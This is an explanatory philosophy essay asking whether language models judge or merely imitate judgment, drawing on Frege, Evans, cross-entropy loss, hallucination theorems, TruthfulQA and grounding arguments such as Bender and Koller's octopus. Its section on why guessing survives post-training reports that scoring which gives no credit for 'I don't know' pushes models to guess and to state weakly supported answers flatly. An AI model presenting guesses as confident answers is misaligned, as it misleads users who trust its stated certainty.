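# Do language models judge, or only imitate judgment? Next-token training and the grasp of what words are about

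## What judging involves, and the argument that language models only appear to do it

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from those likely to come next. Engineers make one by training it on an enormous quantity of human writing. People now use language models to answer questions, draft documents and write software, and much of the output reads as statements of fact. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any judgment lies behind those statements, meaning that something takes them to be true. Sceptics argue that a program trained on text learns how sentences usually continue but gains no grasp of the things the sentences are about, so its statements only imitate judgment. Assessing this argument requires an account of what judging is, most of which was developed long before language models existed.

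A woman standing at a barrier tells the driver behind her, "The bridge is closed." A man who read this in the morning paper says the same sentence to his wife. An actor says it in a play, and a language model prints it in reply to someone who asked for the quickest way to the airport. The woman and the man both take the sentence to be true, she because she can see the barrier and he because he trusts the paper. The actor can say the line without believing it. Whether the model judges the sentence to be true is disputed. The man hasn't seen the bridge either, but a person can judge something to be true after learning it only from text. The argument that the model doesn't judge therefore needs more support than the fact that it learned from text.

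### Thinking, judging and asserting

This debate relies on the German logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between thinking a thought and judging it to be true. By a "thought" he meant the part of a sentence's content that can be true or false, which he took to be something many people can share, not an episode in one person's head. In the translated extracts *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Frege holds that a person can think a thought without judging it. To judge it is to recognise inwardly that it is true, and to assert it is to communicate that recognition. A footnote in *Sense and Reference* (Frege, 1948, translated from an 1892 essay) likewise describes a judgment as "not the mere comprehension of a thought" but the recognition that the thought is true.

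Thinking a thought, judging it true and asserting it are different acts. Someone who says "If the bridge is closed, the ferry will be full" expresses the thought that the bridge is closed but leaves open whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* makes the same point with an example about rain and umbrella sellers. Someone who sees a barrier across the bridge may judge that it is closed and say nothing. A liar asserts something without judging it true, since an insincere assertion is still an assertion. A sentence on a screen is therefore poor evidence by itself of a judgment behind it.

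Adding words to a sentence does not settle whether it expresses a judgment. Frege observed that even a sentence beginning "It is true that" lacks its usual force when an actor says it on stage. The American philosopher Donald Davidson later argued more generally that no conventional sign could guarantee that a speaker is asserting something, because jokers, deceivers and actors would use it too. His reasoning, set out in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, applies directly to language models. If we doubt that a model is judging when it prints "The bridge is closed", the same doubt applies when it prints "I am certain that the bridge is closed". To find out whether the model judged, we have to look at how it produced the sentence.

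A model's false statements, which critics often cite as a sign that it judges nothing, cannot show this by themselves, although the pattern of its errors might. The philosopher Mark Textor has read Frege as holding that a person can only acknowledge a truth that is there, so that a false "judgment" is a failed attempt at one. Van der Schaar (2018), in *Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent*, rejects that reading, noting that Frege spoke of a pseudo-inference when someone reasons from false premises but does not seem to have spoken of a pseudo-judgment. Her reading fits ordinary usage better. If the bridge reopened an hour ago, the man at breakfast has still judged, wrongly, that it is closed.

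Van der Schaar also distinguishes two notions of judgment. When an observer reports that John judges that snow is white, the report treats John's judging as an event in the world. John himself is taking snow to be white, not reporting on himself. Frege's logic requires this first-person notion, and van der Schaar argues that no description of a relation between a thinker and a thought captures it. Researchers can study language models only as observers. They can ask whether some event inside the model does what judging does in people, but a philosopher who thinks only the first-person notion counts will not accept that a positive answer settles whether the model judges.

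### Knowing which bridge

Frege thought that judging involves objects. He distinguished a name's referent, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same referent but different senses. Reference here means the relation between a word (or an internal state) and the thing it is about. Someone listening to an epic poem can enjoy a sentence about Odysseus without caring whether the name refers to anybody, but someone who seriously takes the sentence to be true or false has to suppose that it does. To judge that the bridge is closed is therefore to be concerned with a bridge, which raises the question of what a thinker needs in order to have that bridge in mind. We can call whatever that is "grasp of an object."

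Bertrand Russell could scarcely believe that anyone could make a judgment "without knowing what it is that we are judging or supposing about". Textor's *The Semantic Challenge to Russell's Principle* traces how this idea developed. Russell inferred that people must be directly aware of every constituent of a proposition they understand. He thought people are directly aware only of such things as their own sensations, memories and general ideas, so they could not understand a proposition that had a bridge as a constituent. Gareth Evans, a British philosopher whose *The Varieties of Reference* came out posthumously in 1982, dropped this restriction but still held that a thinker must know which object the thought is about. For Evans, this means being able to tell the object apart from all other things, whether by perceiving it now, being able to recognise it, or knowing facts that are true of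 it alone.

The woman at the barrier perceives the bridge. The man at breakfast might recognise it if he drove there, or might know only that it is the one road bridge over the estuary. A model trained only on text perceives nothing and has no past encounters with the bridge to recognise it by, which leaves distinguishing facts, and text contains many of them. Evans counted such facts as enough. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, doubts that they are. One can know that exactly one thing fits a description without knowing which thing it is, so a distinguishing fact helps only a thinker who can already pick the object out. If Sainsbury is right, distinguishing facts are the weakest of the three ways to think about the bridge, and they seem to be the only one open to a text-trained model.

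Evans's account also suggests that the difficulty varies with the subject matter. He holds that a statue is the thing it is because of its kind and the place it occupies at a given time, while the number three is the thing it is because of its position in the series of numbers. Locating a statue or a bridge plausibly takes some contact with places, but knowing where three comes in the series does not obviously require any senses. A sceptic who follows Evans therefore has a better case about a model's statements on bridges than about its statements on arithmetic.

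Many philosophers, including Sainsbury, think the demand is too high. In Sainsbury's main example, a lecturer tells beginners that David Hume was an eighteenth-century empiricist philosopher, and the students who were listening can now use the name. Evans agreed that people pick up names this easily and can then refer to the bearer, but he held that they might still be unable to think about him. Sainsbury holds that whoever can refer to a thing can think about it. David Kaplan went further. He claimed that just by coining a term for the first child to be born in the twenty-first century, whoever that turned out to be, he could believe of that child that it would be bald. Scott Soames has proposed that understanding and accepting a sentence is enough for believing what it expresses. Tyler Burge, quoted by Grush in *Understanding Evans*, calls Evans's requirements "hardly self-evident". Even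 Gersel, who defends Evans in *Discriminatory Capacities, Russell's Principle, and the Importance of Losing Sight of Objects* (2017), allows that the view has few followers. Gersel argues that Evans meant the demand to ensure that a thinker's concepts are complex enough for thought about an objective world, not to settle what a thought refers to.

Language models don't automatically meet even the weaker demand. Evans described "mouthpiece" cases, such as one in which a bilingual friend has told you when to utter a certain foreign sentence. If you utter it at the right moment, you arguably say what it means without knowing what that is. Sainsbury accepts that this happens, but denies that the students in the lecture are mouthpieces, because they use the name intending to refer to Hume, which is already a way of thinking about Hume. So whether a language model meets the weaker demand depends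 largely on whether anything in it has the same role as that intention. If nothing does, the model seems more like the mouthpiece than the student.

### Tokens, base models and post-training

The sceptical argument concerns a particular way of making language models. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the stages of this process in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field.

A token is the unit that a language model reads and predicts. It may be a whole word or part of one, and each model uses a fixed set of tokens.

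A base model is the product of the first stage of training. Engineers take a neural network (a large web of simple calculating units joined by adjustable connections) and show it text and code from the internet and elsewhere, often trillions of words. They repeatedly adjust the connections so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The resulting model is very good at continuing a document plausibly, but it is not much use as an assistant because it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

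Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training the model on example questions with good answers, then have people rank its responses and adjust it towards the higher-ranked ones. Many developers now also train models on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that runs correctly.

Critics of text-only training often worry about grounding, which is whatever connects a system's symbols or internal states to the things they are about without relying on a reader to interpret them. Millière and Buckner trace the problem to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 compared it to learning a language from a dictionary alone. Each definition leads only to more words, so the learner never connects a word to a thing. Grounding, reference and grasp are easy to confuse, but the mouthpiece case shows why they should be kept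 distinct, since the speaker has no grasp of what the foreign words refer to even though they do refer.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the sceptic's reasoning runs as follows.

1. Judging that something is so requires some grasp of the object the judgment is about.
2. Judging also requires a stance that is sensitive to truth. The thinker holds the content to be true, and would tend to give it up on finding out that it is false.
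3. Next-token training rewards only matching text, that is, giving high probability to whatever token came next.
4. Such training therefore supplies neither the grasp nor the stance.
5. So a model's outputs resemble affirmation without being it.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) defends a strong version of this argument. It describes a model's output as a random walk through a network of tokens, in which each step depends on the text so far. On this account, true and false continuations are drawn from the same distribution, and nothing inside the system separates them. The model produces a true sentence when probable wording happens to match the facts. The paper regards hallucinations, or invented facts, as the system's normal operation rather than a malfunction.

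Judging that the bridge is closed requires both a grasp of what the bridge is and a stance on whether it is closed. The argument is that language models have neither, and lacking either one would be enough to show that they don't judge. Showing that "the bridge" in a model's output really refers to a bridge therefore answers at most half of the argument, because the model might still take no stance on whether the bridge is closed.

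The weak point is the step from 3 to 4, which is valid only if a system acquires nothing except what its training rewards. There is no general reason to believe that. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to reason that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. A model trained only on prediction may learn to translate or to solve mathematical problems, because those abilities improve its predictions. Frege wrote that the motion of the atoms and molecules in his own brain was only a process, no more true or false than an eddy in a river. It does not follow that he never judged anything. Describing a model as a walk through probabilities also leaves out truth, but that does not settle whether another description of the same model would include it.

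This objection shows that prediction could have produced grasp and a truth-sensitive stance, but not that it did. Millière and Buckner themselves grant that next-token prediction does not appear, at first glance, to be the kind of training that would give internal states the function of tracking the world. Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that nothing inside a model separates true from false continuations. That claim can also be tested, but their picture of the random walk does not establish it, because the walk describes only how tokens come out and not what the network computes before each one.

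### Which premise each critic rejects

Sainsbury, Kaplan and Soames give grounds for rejecting premise 1 if "grasp" is used in Evans's sense. Other philosophers accept some version of the premise but reject the first half of premise 4, and Millière and Buckner report two such positions. The first comes from followers of Saul Kripke, who held that a speaker can refer to a thing while knowing little or nothing correct about it. They suggest that a model's words may inherit their reference from the people who wrote the training text. The second comes from Piantadosi and Hill, who argue that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and that text is rich evidence of those relations. Millière and Buckner are unsure whether the statistical patterns a model learns amount to the relations such a theory describes.

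Premise 2 is harder to attack because it is close to a definition of "judgment". The disagreement is over what it takes to have a stance. According to Millière and Buckner, Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model has beliefs and intentions if crediting it with them is the most workable way to explain its behaviour. A philosopher who accepts this has no reason to grant the second half of premise 4 before looking at how models behave. Others would strengthen premise 2 by adding that whoever judges or asserts something must be answerable for it.

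The difference between base models and assistants matters for premise 3. The premise is nearly true by definition for a base model, which will continue a traffic bulletin given its first half, or write the actor's line given the opening of a play. Training scored both kinds of text in the same way. For the assistant that answered the driver, premise 3 is false as stated, because post-training rewarded other things as well. Mollo and Millière, whose view the survey also reports, argue that training on human preferences can give a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world, which training on prediction alone may not do.

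Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that greater scale leaves the underlying computation unchanged, and that adding document search or other tools makes a system more convincing without bringing it closer to knowledge. But they mention post-training only in passing, and it is the obvious basis for an objection. The strength of that objection depends on the kind of post-training. People who rank answers can prefer a pleasant falsehood to an awkward truth, so their rankings reward truth indirectly at best. When a program runs the model's code and checks the output, a pleasing but wrong answer is much less likely to be rewarded. To extend the argument from base models to assistants, a sceptic needs a sixth premise, that nothing in post-training supplies the missing grasp or stance. That premise is about particular training methods, so it could hold for some assistants and not others.

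## What next-token training rewards

A short formula gives the exact content of the sceptic's third premise, that next-token training rewards only matching text. At each position in a text, the training program scores the network's probabilities against the token that came next. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, which Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, writes for a single prediction as

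L = −Σᵢ p(i) log q(i)

L is the loss, which training is meant to reduce. Σᵢ means adding up over every token i in the model's fixed set. The model's probability for token i is q(i). The target, p(i), is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other token, so the sum reduces to −log q for that one token. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A model that gave the actual token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. The program then works out how a small change to each connection in the network would alter the loss, and adjusts the connections to lower it.

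The same words continue differently in different places, so what training lowers is an average over many passages. For the average, p(i) becomes the fraction of cases in which token i came next, and the formula splits into two terms:

average L = −Σᵢ p(i) log p(i) + Σᵢ p(i) log [p(i)/q(i)]

The term without q depends only on the text, so no model can reduce it. The term with q is never negative, and it is zero only when q(i) equals p(i) for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text, regardless of which continuations are true.

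### Canberra and Sydney

Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur 100 times in the training text, followed 70 times by "Canberra", which is correct, and 30 times by "Sydney". A model that predicts 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61 nats

and a model that puts 0.99 on Canberra and 0.01 on Sydney has an average loss of

−0.7 ln 0.99 − 0.3 ln 0.01 ≈ 1.39 nats.

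The model that gives the right answer a probability closer to 1 has more than twice the average loss. Its loss is about a third of a nat lower on each Canberra passage but 3.4 nats higher on each Sydney passage.

The 0.3 for "Sydney" is a forecast of what people write. A geographer with no doubts about Canberra could make the same forecast, so the number isn't evidence that the model doubts which city is the capital. The word that appears on the screen is not much better as evidence, because it also depends on how the software chooses tokens. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates the distribution a model has learned from the samples that users see. This model prints "Canberra" every time if the software always picks the most probable token, but it prints "Sydney" three times in ten if the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

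Real sentences appear in context, which changes the calculation. If half of the 100 passages come from atlases, where Canberra outnumbers Sydney 99 to 1, the other half must favour Sydney 59 to 41 to keep the overall split at 70 to 30 in Canberra's favour. The table compares a model that ignores context with one that uses it.

| Where the sentence occurs | Canberra : Sydney | Loss when predicting 0.7 and 0.3 everywhere | Loss when predicting each setting's own split |
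|---|---|---|---|
| Atlases | 99 : 1 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Elsewhere | 41 : 59 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| All passages | 70 : 30 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Telling the settings apart cuts the average loss by about 0.24 nats. For one sentence, a model could do this by associating atlases with the word "Canberra". But writers who name Australia's capital correctly also tend to be right about Canada, Turkey and Brazil, so a page that has just named Ottawa as Canada's capital is more likely to continue with "Canberra". A network that learns which sources are accurate and what answers they give can improve its predictions on thousands of questions. A loss with no term for truth can therefore still favour a network that tracks accuracy. The same network will also predict "Sydney" more strongly than before when the surrounding text suggests a careless writer.

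Experiments show that ordinary next-token training can have this effect. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a language model on questions and answers about them. The training text also contained statements saying who each alias referred to, each marked with one of two random strings of letters as a tag. Statements with one tag always matched the answers, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, using both tags but no questions. Afterwards, it answered questions better about the new aliases whose statements had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and favouring the reliable tag did not lower the loss in that later stage of training.

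However, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the person behind an alias, it did better on aliases introduced by a tag it had never seen than on those introduced by the reliable tag, and they could not explain why. In a related experiment, *Taken out of context* (2023) trained models on conflicting claims about a set of chatbots from two invented news outlets, and the models gave the more reliable outlet's answers. In both experiments, "reliable" meant agreeing with the rest of the training text. A model trained this way learns which sources the other text supports, and that text must be mostly right for those sources to be the accurate ones.

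### Errors that people share

Sometimes the surrounding text gives no clue to which answer is correct. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a share of exactly 50%.

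The outcome depended on the kind of errors in the text. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable connections) preferred the correct solution in 59% of pairs, although smaller models showed no such preference. When all the errors on a type of problem came from one consistent false rule, the figure was about 49%. The pattern held in larger models, up to 3 billion parameters, at 55 to 57% with random errors and about 50% with the consistent rule. Models favored the false rule if it was also more common than the truth, preferring the wrong solution in 90% of pairs when wrong solutions outnumbered right ones four to one.

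Matching the text exactly would have given 50% in both conditions, so the loss itself did not reward the extra nine points. A natural explanation is that a network learns one correct rule more easily than thousands of unrelated mistakes. Krestnikov tried to show something like this but withdrew the claim when two control experiments failed to support it. One consistent false rule, of a different design, also lost out to the correct answer, so it is still unclear which false rules do not. Krestnikov concludes that the objective contains no inherent "truth compass" within these settings, and makes no claim about commercial models.

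Popular misconceptions resemble the consistent rule more than the random errors, since many people make the same mistake in the same words. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects from health to superstition. The best model tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is glass that reflects light, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

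A larger model fits its training text better, so this result is expected if that text contains the superstition. But Lin and colleagues tried out more than half the questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it reliably got right, so the remaining questions may instead exploit weaknesses unrelated to imitation, such as trouble with odd phrasing. However, larger models did better than smaller ones on control questions with the same phrasing but no misconception behind them, which favours the imitation explanation. A prompt encouraging truthfulness raised the share of true answers but not the share that were both true and informative, which was only 21%, so the gain came from noncommittal replies.

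Those models were from 2021. The 2023 survey *AI Deception* reported that GPT-4 still answered fewer than 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. It attributed such errors to a difference in goals, since imitating text is not the same as modelling the world accurately. The goals do differ, but the atlas example shows that modelling the world can be a way to imitate text.

### Errors from flawless text

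Error-free training text would remove imitative falsehoods, but a base model would still make other errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by relating the task of generating valid statements to the task of classifying statements as valid or not.

Their proof starts from a finite set of plausible statements, divided into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text contains only valid statements. In the classification task, half the statements come from the same distribution as the training text and half are errors picked at random, each with equal chance. Any base model can serve as a classifier here if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. The theorem is that

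err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side, err, is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error. On the right, err_iiv is the fraction of statements that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training distribution.

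The factor of 2 comes from comparing the classifier's two kinds of mistake with the model's probability of generating errors. The first kind is an error above the threshold, which the classifier wrongly passes. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the classification task, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The second kind is a valid statement below the threshold. If these statements make up a share s of the training distribution, they add s/2 to the classifier's error rate. The model gives everything below the threshold a total probability within δ of s, and the valid statements there account for at most |V|/|E| of it, because none has a probability above 1/|E|. The errors below the threshold therefore have a total probability of at least s − |V|/|E| − δ. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

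The bound is informative only when errors greatly outnumber valid statements and δ is small. Birthdays meet the first condition, with 364 wrong dates for each right one. Kalai and colleagues argue that training pushes δ towards zero. If the total probability of the statements above the threshold were too high or too low, scaling it down or up would lower the loss, so a network flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up making it.

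For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a learner could discover, the published version of the work gives a more concrete bound. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, sr is the fraction of them that state a fact appearing exactly once, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of items seen only once so far. If a fifth of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The correction for sample size is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for a hundred million, so a fifth is a good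 approximation only for very large collections.

The theorem extends a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) to models that respond to prompts and may answer "I don't know". It gives no useful bound on errors about national capitals, which appear often in text, and some errors have other causes. For example, models have been notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles are usually mentioned many times too. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be poor at storing titles.

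The inequality also counts against part of the sceptic's case. It implies that a well-calibrated base model that rarely generates errors must usually give valid statements higher probabilities than invalid ones. If it errs 5% of the time and the other terms are negligible, its probabilities misclassify at most 2.5% of statements. Such a model would contradict Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that nothing in a model separates true continuations from false ones. But the theorem assumes that every statement in the training text is valid. Where people have also written "Sydney", the probabilities separate what people write from what they don't.

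### Why guessing survives post-training

The proof doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable for every system. A program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and prints "I don't know" in response to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very badly. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, also points out that models can abstain when they are uncertain. Developers could use post-training to teach them this, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training already reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

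"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes much of the remaining guessing to the way researchers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability c of being right then scores c points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever c is above zero. Of the ten popular tests the paper examines, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. The paper proposes stating a threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if c is above t. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points.

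The 2026 paper reports an experiment on this incentive. Four leading models each answered 4,326 factual questions, first in the ordinary way and then with a safeguard that made the model produce two answers and abstain if they disagreed. The safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The researchers then stated in each question that abstaining would earn half the credit of a correct answer, which creates the same incentive as deducting a point for a wrong answer. When the scoring included that deduction, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same reversal. This is good evidence about which behaviour the scores favour. It is harder to say how much of today's guessing they cause, because that depends on how closely developers tune their models to these tests.

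An exam candidate who guesses writes down an answer without judging it to be true. Tuning an assistant on the same kind of scoring similarly encourages it to state an answer flatly, even when its internal states only weakly favour that answer. This is another reason not to infer a judgment from confident wording, though researchers can still look for signs of confidence inside the network.

### From the objective to "nothing but prediction"

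We can't tell from the loss how a trained network arrives at its probabilities, because the formula contains the probabilities but not the process that produced them. One network might have stored the answer to every multiplication in its training text, while another calculates each answer. If they give the same probabilities on that text, they have the same loss, but only the second will get new multiplications right. Describing both as "predicting the next token" is accurate but leaves out this difference.

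The redescription fallacy is the inference from "trained to predict tokens" to "does nothing but predict tokens". Millière and Buckner argue that it ignores post-training and treats a system's training objective as a complete description of the system. Calling a model "autocomplete" doesn't justify the inference either. Kalai and colleagues' theorem applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language, however it generates text, and they consider producing one word at a time no more significant in a model than in a human speaker.

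Pietsch goes further and argues that prediction leads a network to learn causal and definitional structure, in a way that resembles a controlled experiment. Across a huge variety of passages, changing "Australia" to "Canada" changes what comes next, while changing "is" to "remains" mostly does not, and training adjusts the network to reflect which differences matter. This is a plausible account of how a network could learn more than word frequencies. But it explains how the network could learn about the world only if the training text is well chosen, a condition Pietsch adds. A network trained on text in which everyone named Sydney as Australia's capital would learn the wrong structure just as efficiently.

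Not every success shows that a network has learned such structure. Millière and Buckner point out that a model may produce plausible chess moves because its training text contains thousands of recorded games, and sceptics can say that apparent reasoning is interpolation between memorised examples. Settling such cases takes experiments on trained models. But the objective and the training text do limit what a model is likely to learn, and these limits differ for the two things the sceptic says are missing.

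Information about Australia helps a network predict text, so next-token training is no evidence that the network lacks it. But a thinker who judges must also give up a content on finding it false, and next-token training doesn't require this. Suppose a base model contained a perfect record of the world's capitals. If it were continuing a post by someone who thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, the loss would still be lowest if it predicted "Sydney". The training objective therefore gives the sceptic a much stronger case that base models lack the stance of judgment than that they lack a grasp of what words are about.

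## Arguments that text alone cannot connect words to things

Storing information about Australia can help a network predict text, but some philosophers and linguists argue that it would not give the network a grasp of Australia, because text contains only words and not the things they stand for. If they are right, no model trained only on text can grasp what its words are about, and we can know this without examining the model's internals. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), gives the best-known recent version of the argument, which builds on two older thought experiments.

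### The room and the dictionary

In 1980, the American philosopher John Searle described a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese answers questions written in Chinese by following rules for using a library of Chinese books. People outside think the person understands Chinese, but the person understands none of it. Critics replied that the understanding might belong to the whole system of person, rules and books, and philosophers still disagree about this. Searle aimed his argument at any system that manipulates symbols according to rules, wherever the rules came from, so it doesn't depend on what a system could learn from text.

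In Harnad's dictionary argument, the learner has only definitions, which lead to more words. A codebreaker with the same dictionary might work out what some words mean, perhaps by spotting twelve that behave like the names of months, because the codebreaker already knows about months and can look for words to match them. Harnad's learner has nothing to match the words to.

One objection is that people learn most of their words from other words. Blind people know a great deal about colour because sighted people have told them about it, and a language model might likewise be grounded indirectly, through the experience of the people who wrote its training text. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, accepts part of this objection. He counts a word as directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the things it names, and he agrees that most words don't need direct grounding. A child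 who knows boats, water and passengers can learn "ferry" from a definition. Harnad and his colleagues found that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary.

But Harnad argues that those 1,000 words can't get their grounding from definitions too, or the learner would again be defining words only by other words. A blind person understands a description of colour because enough of its words connect to things that person has touched, heard or done. A text-trained model has no such starting set. Harnad thinks a model that was also a robot, able to recognise and handle what its basic words refer to, would have a chance of meaning what it said.

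Harnad's regress argument convincingly shows that definitions have to end in something other than definitions. A further argument is needed to show that they must end in the learner's own perception and action, rather than in some other connection to the world. Mollo and Millière, to whom Harnad was partly replying, hold that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for connecting words to things.

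### The octopus

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, and understanding as working out that intention. They also recognise conventional meaning, which is whatever an expression contributes in every context. They argue that a system trained only on form doesn't get enough information to learn either kind of meaning, because both connect language to something outside it.

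Bender and Koller illustrate this argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at statistics, and he eventually learns to predict how B will reply to almost anything. Then he cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

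The octopus manages small talk well, since replies like B's are good enough. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so he can't build the catapult. But he has noticed that B used to praise similar messages, so he replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A may find this sensible, but Bender and Koller say that is because A is supplying the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. The octopus has seen nothing in the old conversations that would help him answer, so he would not be able to pass as B. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!"

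The last part of the story is a poor prediction of how today's assistants behave, since they give usable advice about bears. The octopus had overheard only two people, neither of whom had met a bear, whereas language models are trained on many accounts of such meetings. The assistants' success doesn't strictly refute Bender and Koller, who were discussing systems trained on form alone, because assistants have also had post-training and many have trained on images. But as Bender and Koller acknowledge, the bear scene tests reasoning and inventiveness as well as reference, so neither success nor failure in it shows by itself whether a system connects words to things.

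Their definitions don't settle the matter either. If meaning is a relation between forms and something else, a corpus of forms leaves out one side of it. But a learner might still infer something about the missing side, just as shadows reveal something about the objects that cast them. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, concluded that nobody had given a definitive reason why such models could not come to understand language, though they thought it far from obvious that the models could.

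One detail of the story holds despite these objections. Bender and Koller say that the octopus could not pick out, from a row of objects, the one that "coconut" refers to. This would be true however well he conversed, and it can support a better argument.

### A world with east and west exchanged

Imagine a planet that is an exact mirror image of Earth. Its north pole is still in the north, but it spins the other way, so the sun comes up on the side we would call west. The people there call that side "east". Their bodies are mirrored too, and the hand they call "right" is one we would call left. Every sentence in our libraries also appears in theirs, and is true there if it is true here, even though their word "east" stands for the direction we call west. For example, people on both planets can truly say "The sun rises in the east", "Japan is east of China" and "Anyone facing north has east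 on the right".

(The laws of physics have to be mirrored as well. Physicists have known since 1957 that some radioactive decays distinguish left from right, so with our laws the physics textbooks on the two planets would differ.)

The argument starts with engineers on each planet training a language model, using the same software and the same random starting values.

1. The two planets produce exactly the same text.
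2. The same training on the same text produces the same model, down to the last digit.
3. The word "east" stands for different directions on the two planets.
4. So nothing in the text, or in the model taken by itself, settles which direction "east" stands for.

More text would not settle which side of the world "east" refers to. The corpus could include the statement that a compass needle points north and that east is a quarter turn clockwise from there, but "clockwise" has been exchanged too. Any text that ties "east" to one side of the world does so through something else that is also mirrored. Unlike the bear scene, this argument involves no prediction about what models will fail to do, so it can't be refuted by building better models.

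The "east" example relies on an unusually neat symmetry. If we exchanged what "coconut" and "rope" stand for and left everything else alone, the text would soon be false, because people eat coconuts and tie knots in ropes. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to extend this exchange to any words, by shuffling every object in the world and reinterpreting every verb and adjective to match. But "eats" then stands for a bizarre relation that nobody would have a word for. For most ordinary words, then, text narrows down the natural candidates for their meaning much further than it does for "east". How much further is a question for experiments, including those that compare text-trained models with image-trained ones.

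The symmetry is also easy to break, because showing a learner which hand is the right one would also settle what "left", "clockwise", "east" and "west" mean. This fits Harnad's claim that a small number of grounded words can support the rest, but it means that a learner with only text might be missing very little.

To reach their conclusion, sceptics must also assume that a thinker can have east in mind only if something in the thinker settles which direction east is. Philosophers who think a word's reference passes down a chain of speakers will reject this assumption. On their view, "east" refers to east when our model uses it and to west when its twin does, although the two models are identical.

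Evans requires a thinker to be able to tell the object of a thought apart from everything else, and someone who agrees with him has more reason to accept the addition. The model can produce a distinguishing fact, that east is where the sun rises on Earth, but its twin produces the same sentence about a different planet. The sentence singles out our east only if "Earth" already refers to our planet. Sainsbury had a similar doubt about distinguishing facts.

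### What assertions can teach

Bender and Koller's second example is computer code. They argue that a system trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without ever seeing what any program does when it runs, could not learn what the programs do. They concede that the unit tests programmers write, which are short pieces of code that specify what a program should output, might amount to a weak form of grounding. A line such as "assert x == 3" usually appears where x really is 3.

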